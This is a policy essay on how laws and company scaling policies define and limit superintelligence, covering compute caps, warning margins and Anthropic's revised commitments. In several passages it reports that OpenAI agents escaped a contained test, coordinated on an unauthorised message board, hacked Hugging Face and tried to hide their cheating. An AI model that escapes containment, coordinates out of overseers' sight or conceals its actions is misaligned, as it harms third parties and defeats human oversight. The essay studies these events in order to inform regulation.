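The Act's standard of exceeding humans in most domains is harder to apply. The index counts ties as successes, so Claude Fable 5.2 did better than the professional on at most 41.3 percent of projects. That is under half, but it doesn't settle whether the model meets the standard, because a project is not a domain and the model was compared with a different specialist each time. The projects range from architecture to animation and data analysis, and few people could do 41 percent of them to a professional standard. The model therefore does worse than a team of specialists but might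 do better than any one person, and a court would have to decide which comparison matters.

Under the September summary, the ban would probably have covered the model, which was already on sale, because it matches professionals across a fairly broad range of work.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Cooperating agents may be able to do things that none could do alone.

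The Act also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating. If the capacity to deceive is enough for a ban, present models are already illegal. A ban on precursors works like a set of capability thresholds at which no safeguard is good enough.

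An earlier Senate bill has a stricter definition, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it to set up a federal testing programme, without banning superintelligence. To count, an AI must have three characteristics:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed humans in most domains or tasks.
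- It can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Requiring all three makes the definition less likely to cover a harmless system, but it gives a developer three ways to argue that a dangerous one is exempt.

Other drafters define superintelligence by the harm it could do. *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, covers any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues at MIRI use the same definition in their draft agreement. A British bill concerns AI that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that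 rarely becomes law.

These definitions are closer to what people fear, because they would exclude a brilliant but harmless system and include a narrower one that could still overpower everyone. However, nobody can safely test whether a system meets them.

| Text | What it covers | Would Claude Fable 5.2 count? |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement on Superintelligence** | AI significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
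| **The Act, early summary** | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Probably |
| **The Act, as introduced** | AI that exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which humans and which domains |
| **Hawley and Blumenthal's bill** | AI with all three listed characteristics | Unclear, especially on self-modification |
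| **MIRI's draft agreement** | AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Presumably not, but nobody can test this safely |
| **The British bill** | AI able to damage national security by neutralising human authorities | Unclear |

The draft treaty avoids the problem with a legal presumption. If a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation, everyone must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to find out whether the developer broke the limits, not judge how capable the system would be. The main limit is on the amount of computation used in training.

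### How a compute cap works

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, such as multiplying or adding two numbers. Engineers can estimate the total in advance with a rule of thumb:

> operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer chooses the model's size and the amount of text before training starts, so a regulator can refuse permission before the system exists. Inspectors can also check the hardware, because the number of operations can't exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time.

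Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic rate for large training runs, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the threshold for the ban. A small hidden group could therefore evade monitoring but would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

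Earlier proposals set different limits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10^25. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 operations for an international body. The numbers vary partly because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model.

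### How quickly a cap goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need fewer after t years:

> operations needed after t years = C / g^t

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take about 2.8 × 10^22 in two years. The 16 hidden chips could then train an equally capable model in 50 days instead of five years, and the run would be far below the ban's threshold.

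Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold progress a year. Even at that rate, the cap becomes much less effective within a few years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the proposed limit. After 15 months at that rate, an equally capable model could be trained within the limit.

A cap can allow for this by leaving a margin below the dangerous level. If the danger starts at M times the cap, the time before a dangerous model fits under it is:

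> years of protection = ln(M) / ln(g)

| Danger starts at | Sixfold yearly progress | Threefold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 times the cap** | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| **100 times the cap** | 2.6 years | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| **1,000 times the cap** | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 17 years |

Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. One discovery of that size would use up most of a tenfold margin.

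Anthropic has since given outsiders another reason to doubt high compute caps. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill classes a system as "advanced" only above 10^26, so it would have missed most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. The Sanders and Casar threshold is 10^25, but Kaplan didn't say how many of the models would have crossed it.

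Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator would therefore need access to company records or chips. He also wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting access to chips might slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of large models.

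A training cap also does little about existing models, since developers can still run more copies of them or let them reason for longer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use too, which requires more invasive inspections. They want the halt to begin before anyone trains such a model.

### Can drafters keep a cap useful?

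The simplest way to keep efficiency gains from eroding the cap is to lower it as efficiency improves, and the MIRI agreement allows its members to change the limits. But regulators would have to know how fast efficiency was improving, which means testing what models of different sizes can do. The cap would therefore still depend on capability tests, although regulators could run them on small, legal models.

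Eventually, the cap would also become too low to enforce. A gaming computer that performs 10^14 useful operations a second can do about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If regulators cut a cap of 10^24 operations to a sixth of its value each year, it would fall to that level in just over three years. This estimate ignores the computer's limited memory, which would make large models difficult to train. Governments would then have to monitor people's home computers, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

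They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, with exemptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. If these measures slowed progress from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last 11 years instead of less than three.

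This is the strongest answer to erosion, because it slows the process that makes the cap obsolete. It also creates another recognition problem, because a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train might work equally well for a general one, and somebody would have to decide whether publishing it was a crime. Having only a small number of human experts to monitor is also less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Inspectors would have to watch what existing models were working on, as well as what people were training.

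Drafters can also set the cap far below the level they think is dangerous, as Scher and colleagues do. This leaves more room for error, but it forbids many harmless systems. Under their cap, a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal, even though nobody thinks DeepSeek-R1 is superhuman. People could keep using existing models, so the main loss would be the benefits of better ones.

Many supporters of compute thresholds want to use them to choose which models to test rather than which to ban. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (Transformer, 2024) recommends testing every model above a threshold and restricting only those found to be dangerous. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls compute an excellent initial filter and recommends combining it with capability evaluations. This approach would spare small companies expensive tests and let developers sell large models that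 proved harmless.

That arrangement can't fully work under an absolute rule, because the second stage requires someone to build the model first. Regulators could approve training in small steps and test the model after each one, halting training well before they expected the model to become superhuman. They would then need a capability threshold at which to stop, with a margin wide enough to cover whatever the model might gain in the next step.

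## What happens when capabilities arrive unexpectedly?

A regulator that approves training in small steps has to guess how much a model might gain in the next step. A company that follows its own capability thresholds has to make the same guess. They can be wrong in four ways:

- A model reaches a known threshold earlier than anyone expected.
- Better tools, prompts or extra training make a model more capable after it has passed its tests.
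- A model has a dangerous ability for which nobody wrote a threshold.
- Progress itself speeds up, so every later threshold arrives sooner.

### How much warning is enough?

Suppose tests raise the alarm at one level of capability and the model becomes dangerous at B times that level, where B is the warning margin. If capability doubles every d months, the model needs log₂(B) doublings to get from one level to the other:

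> notice = d × log₂(B)

The developer may not hear the alarm at once. If it tests every t months, a model can pass the alarm level the day after a test, and the developer then finds out t months later. Installing the safeguards takes another L months. The warning comes in time if:

> d × log₂(B) ≥ t + L

Suppose a developer leaves a fourfold margin below the dangerous level of capability, tests every three months and takes six months to install safeguards. It needs the margin to last nine months. The margin lasts 12 months if capability doubles every six months, but only six if capability doubles every three, in which case the model could be dangerous for three months before the safeguards are ready. The break-even doubling time is four and a half months.

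Published estimates for software and hacking tasks fall on both sides of that line. The shortest estimate in the table comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's updated figures.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Notice with a fourfold margin | Margin needed for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 14 months | 2.4 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 3.8 times |
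| METR, from 2023 on | 4.3 months | 8.6 months | 4.3 times |
| *METR Time Horizons*, recent models | 3.5 months | 7 months | 5.9 times |

These doubling times are for the length of tasks that models can complete. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a worrying score from a dangerous ability in, for example, biology, so the formula is better for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

Frequent testing can't make up for slow safeguards. With a doubling time of three months, the developer would have six months of notice and need all of it to prepare the safeguards, so even continuous testing would leave no slack. The developer would do better to widen the margin or start on the safeguards before any alarm, as Anthropic did when it published its ASL-3 plans seven months before it needed them.

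A developer that runs out of time can still halt development and secure the weights when the warning comes, then take as long as it likes over the safeguards. Developers can therefore use the formula to work out when following the rule will start to require a pause.

### The Mythos Preview jump

The formula assumes steady growth. A single jump larger than B between two tests would take a model from below the alarm level to beyond the danger level without warning.

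Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, came uncomfortably close to such a jump. Anthropic tracks its models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Until then, its models had gained almost 16 points a year. On the company's graph, Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. That gain would have taken about six months at the earlier rate.

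If capability doubles every 4.3 months, six months of progress multiplies it by about 2.6. A jump of that size would use up most of a fourfold margin between the alarm level and the danger level. A model just below the alarm level before the jump would be less than three months from the danger level after it.

Anthropic could not tell whether the jump was the start of a faster trend. It estimated that progress was 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend changed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed at Claude Opus 4.6. Nine days after Mythos Preview, the company announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend.

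When a model reaches a threshold early, a capability-indexed rule requires the developer to put the required safeguard in place immediately or stop. An absolute rule requires nothing unless the unexpected gain makes the model superhuman, in which case the developer has accidentally broken the rule.

### Gains after the tests

Developers can also make a model more capable without training a new one. Suppose that, after the tests, someone finds a way of using the model that multiplies its capability by e. That gain comes out of the warning margin:

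> notice = d × log₂(B / e)

A fourfold margin gives 12 months' notice if the doubling time is six months. An unexpected twofold gain cuts that notice to six months, and a fourfold gain eliminates it.

New training methods can add a lot of capability on their own. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5 to 25 percent, and the best score on FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, rose from about 10 to 25 percent. They write that these and similar gains came largely without bigger training runs, after developers began using reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning. Those scores came from new models, but a developer could also apply a new training method to a model it had already tested.

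A company can also run a model with far more computing power than its testers used. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference between AI companies and ordinary users at roughly 10,000 times.

Under a capability-indexed rule, the developer can repeat the tests whenever tools or methods change. If it runs the model on its own machines, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model. It can't do either for copies of weights it has already published.

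An absolute rule handles this surprise badly because it governs building, and someone could make a legally built model superhuman a year later with better tools. The early summary of Sanders and Casar's ban addressed this by covering any system that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, but a developer can't test modifications that nobody has invented yet.

### A danger that nobody listed

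In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its most advanced models in what it called "a highly isolated environment". Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to pursue the goal they had in the test.

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and together they pursued goals that none could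 have achieved alone. (Axios had put the number of escaped agents at more than a thousand.)

OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger and set thresholds for hacking in its framework. But the three kinds of danger the framework tracked did not include the ability of separate agents to find each other and organise. A test of one agent's hacking skill could easily miss what hundreds could do together.

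The hacking itself may not have required a frontier model. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told reporters that his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, a stricter hacking threshold for the newest models would have missed much of the problem.

The incident also showed that a safeguard against one danger can hinder the response to another. Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse the attack, but safeguards on the leading American models blocked the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead.

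A rule tied to a list of capabilities requires nothing when an unlisted one appears. General safeguards such as strong containment may still help, and the developer can write a new threshold afterwards. That is reasonable if people can recover from the first incident, as they could from this one.

An absolute rule doesn't need a list of dangers, because it forbids all superhuman systems. This is an advantage with the most capable systems, whose dangers are the hardest to predict. But the rule would probably have allowed OpenAI's test, since none of the agents was superhuman by itself. It would have covered the incident only if its drafters counted the whole group as one system and considered that system superhuman.

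### Progress speeds up at Anthropic

AI companies use their models to do AI research, and faster research could mean that models reach every threshold sooner. In the example with a fourfold margin and a doubling time of six months, the developer has 12 months' notice and needs nine. If progress becomes s times as fast, the notice falls to 12/s months. The developer still has enough time if progress speeds up by a third, but a doubling would cut the notice to six months.

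In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Some of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff with a small sample and coarse answer options, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

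METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence outsiders could not see, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied the company's records on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the staff did not ask to try the unreleased models.

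METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa explains, it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

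The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were still unreleased. The data from public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but adding the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

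METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious argument, but it means companies have the strongest reason to withhold the evidence regulators most need.

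### How far off were the forecasts?

METR wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If the actual figure is 2, the increase was three to seven times as large as Greenblatt expected. If it is 1.3, at the low end of what METR thinks plausible, his forecast was about right.

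Anthropic's reasoning in April also looks too cautious now. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. By October, staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, and METR estimated that overall progress had already about doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the comparison is rough.

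Individual productivity is a poor guide to the pace of research because a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to avoid relying on polls by starting from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merge each day, which was eight times its 2021 to 2024 level. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

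METR also found no clear bottleneck to stop progress from accelerating further, though it was not confident about this. A developer might therefore lose time even after the warning. In the earlier example, if progress doubles in speed halfway through the warning margin, the notice falls from 12 months to nine, which is only just enough.

### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

On 10 November, Anthropic determined, based on its expectations, that it had met its threshold of doubled progress. METR's findings suggest that it may have done so months earlier.

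In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. It was less definite in an unpublished version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also called it "plausible" there that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version.

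METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' report alongside the policy, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

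The threshold now applies on either view, so the dispute is mainly about when Anthropic crossed it. If that happened in mid-July, the company recognised it almost four months late. With progress at double speed, that delay equals nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

A threshold of exactly 2 was likely to cause this problem, because the measurement isn't precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If the rule had required action as soon as a doubling was plausible, the private report would have triggered it in August. Anthropic had already used this kind of standard for weapons when it activated ASL-3.

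Companies may also depart from their thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a leading company to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if crossing it seems harmless. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously risky model even if it technically stays below a threshold. If he is right, a company's response depends more on its own judgment of the risk than on its thresholds.

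A capability-indexed rule can include a threshold for changes in the speed of research, as Anthropic's does, but the developer should also revise all its other warning margins when the speed changes. Such changes are less of a problem for an absolute rule, because its release condition must be met before anyone may build a superhuman system. Even if safety researchers take 30 years to meet it, the rule won't permit one in the meantime. Faster research would still bring permitted models closer to the forbidden level and make compute caps go out of date sooner.

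### Do abilities appear abruptly?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often a larger model suddenly gains an ability that smaller ones lack. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but versions above a certain size were much better at it. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

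Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. The chance of success is then p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
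| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's skill can improve steadily while its test score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the improvement looked much smoother.

A danger can arrive suddenly even when the underlying skill improves gradually. Someone breaking into a bank's computers may get nothing from nine successful steps if the tenth fails. Testers who measure each step separately can see its success rate rise from 50 to 80 percent while the complete attack still usually fails. But they have to know what the steps are, and they won't for a danger that nobody has thought of.

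Later researchers tried to forecast the jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared at a smaller model size than usual. By measuring how much the extra training lowered that size, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That range is useful to a developer planning its next model, but the method requires a test for the ability.

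Forecasts of average performance can also fail when developers change their methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Extending a straight line through the earlier results would have underestimated progress, even if no single ability had appeared abruptly.

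### Does an absolute rule avoid the worst surprises?

An absolute rule keeps developers away from the systems they know least about. No one has data from superhuman models, so any forecast of what they could do has to extrapolate beyond what anyone has measured. Hugging Face could investigate its break-in and repair the damage, but people might not recover from a similar surprise involving a superintelligence.

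The rule can still fail near the boundary. A permitted model might cross it by getting better tools, working with many copies of itself, or coming out of training more capable than expected. Regulators would need their own warning margin below the forbidden level, and the same formula applies, with L now meaning the time needed to make everyone stop. With a fourfold margin, a doubling time of three months and tests every three months, they would have three months to enforce a halt. That might be enough for one company, but it is very little time for an international agreement.

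A regulator that relied only on a compute cap would not be testing capabilities, so it could indefinitely miss a model crossing a capability threshold. Watching product launches wouldn't be enough either, because, as Brinsa notes, a model can be helping with research inside a company while the public sees only the previous generation.

### Would understanding predict new abilities?

If researchers could see an ability forming inside a model, they might get a warning before it showed up in tests. The best evidence for this comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then fairly suddenly learned to solve those too. The researchers worked out the method it used, which let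 them measure how much of that method was in place at each stage of training. They found that it had been forming gradually well before the test scores jumped.

But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure because they had already studied the finished network. To predict a new ability in a frontier model, researchers would have to recognise parts of a mechanism they had never seen complete. The tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did not even improve predictions of how current models would respond to small changes in a prompt.

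Interpretability might help most with skills that a model already has but doesn't show, such as the hacking knowledge that Shone and Dunlap detected in models supposedly trained to forget it. A developer who knew it was still there could expect better prompting or a little training to bring it out.

It would probably have helped less with the other surprises of 2026. Whether agents find a way to organise depends partly on what they can reach and what the other agents do, so an inspector could understand one agent very well and still fail to predict how the group will behave. The speed of Anthropic's research depends on hiring, computing power and many small improvements in method, as well as on its models. After METR had 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and researchers, both organisations were still unsure how to fit the evidence together.

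## Do the rules hold when they become costly?

A capability threshold constrains a developer very little until a model comes near it. Then the developer may have to give up sales or its lead over rivals, and outsiders learn how committed it was to its promise. Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind, withdrew the central promise before that promise ever required it to stop a model.

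### What Anthropic promised, and what it promises now

Anthropic originally wrote in 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

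Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or every top competitor has strong safety measures, and neither looks likely soon. Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safety of every serious rival. In April the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which does not commit it to pausing.

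Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds, in biology for example, had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might be unable to build the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the most capable models. RAND had judged that nobody could yet reach its highest security level, which is meant to stop the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

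Anthropic has replaced the commitment with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In a Risk Report, it must assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The roadmap lists public goals, and the company grades its own progress towards them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, and it could have carried on building if it had failed.

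### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, whose primer had helped to popularise if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had compared such commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases, tests and improves. He thought that a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades, and that companies should therefore start with rough rules and expect to revise them. He now considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

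Strict rules can also discourage honesty. If a company must take ruinously expensive measures once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it has a reason not to declare it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, keep it but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, though they would also have liked Anthropic to bind itself in less demanding ways, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

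Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start, in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

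Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this belief is what matters. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but says it still broke promises people had relied on, which made future agreements between companies, and with governments, harder to reach. His argument is the stronger one, because a company that puts "a public commitment" at the top of a document can't expect readers to treat a footnote as the real policy.

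The change made a practical difference within nine months. According to Williams and Freund, the automated-research threshold in version 3.0 used the definition Anthropic had previously given the higher of its two older thresholds. Anthropic revised the definition twice more and determined in November that it had met the threshold. The old policy would have required it to have adequate safeguards, pause or publicly invoke the escape clause, but the new one allowed it to continue while it worked towards its goals and reported the risks.

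### Was the fault in the thresholds, the promise or the competition?

A company that can rewrite its own rule will tend to keep it only while:

> cost of stopping < cost of breaking the promise

Competition makes it harder for a company to stop, because customers may leave for a rival's better model. If the company has only made a voluntary promise to stop, the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. Vague thresholds reduce even that, because the company can say that its model has not clearly crossed one.

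Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It kept its promise to meet its ASL-3 standard, at what it called reasonable cost, but changed the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected the cost to be prohibitive. Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Other companies reason similarly. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

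Ambiguous thresholds seem to have done less damage. They weakened Anthropic's case for asking others to follow, but did not stop it from switching on stronger safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the biology threshold. A single company that promised never to build superintelligence without a scientific consensus would have faced the same competition and would have given up much more by stopping.

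A law that bound every American developer would give each one less reason to break the rules, because it would add a penalty and hold back domestic rivals. Chinese companies would still be free to compete. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American developers' computing power would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, but they suggest that Anthropic has more reason to reject a unilateral rule for fear of OpenAI than the United States has to reject a national rule for fear of China.

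### Retroactive commitments

A broader criticism, which would apply even if no company had ever edited its policy, is that thresholds seem firm only while they are distant. As models get closer to a threshold, people get used to what the models can do and set the threshold higher. A careful developer writing its thresholds in 2020 might well have promised to stop if a model could break into well-protected systems without human guidance, if agents escaped a test and attacked another company, or if AI doubled the pace of the developer's own research. By November 2026 all three had happened, or very probably had, and the leading companies were still building stronger models.

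The reply is that people in 2020 knew very little about where the danger would begin. They could just as easily have promised to stop at a model that could pass a medical exam. Keeping that promise would have meant giving up years of benefits for little extra safety. Thresholds should change when evidence shows they were in the wrong place.

Nobody can check what people would have written in 2020, so it is too easy to choose examples that suit the argument. Anthropic's actual revisions are better evidence, and they are mixed:

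- In 2023 Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 it made this a prompt for further tests, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, needed those safeguards.
- It also promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having done so in the detail it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated.
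- On 10 February 2026, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

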